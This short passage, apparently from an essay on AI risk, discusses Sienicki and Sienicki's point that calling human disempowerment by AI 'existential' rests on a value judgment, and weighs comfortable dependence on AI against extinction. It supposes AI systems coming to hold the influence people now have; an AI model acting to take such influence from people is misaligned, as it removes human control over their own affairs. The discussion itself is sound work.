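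Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling disempowerment existential involves a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter, and no evidence about AI can settle that judgment. Comfortable dependence seems much better than extinction, because people would still have good lives and might someday get another chance to choose. It seems worse than today's world mainly for people who already have some security and influence.
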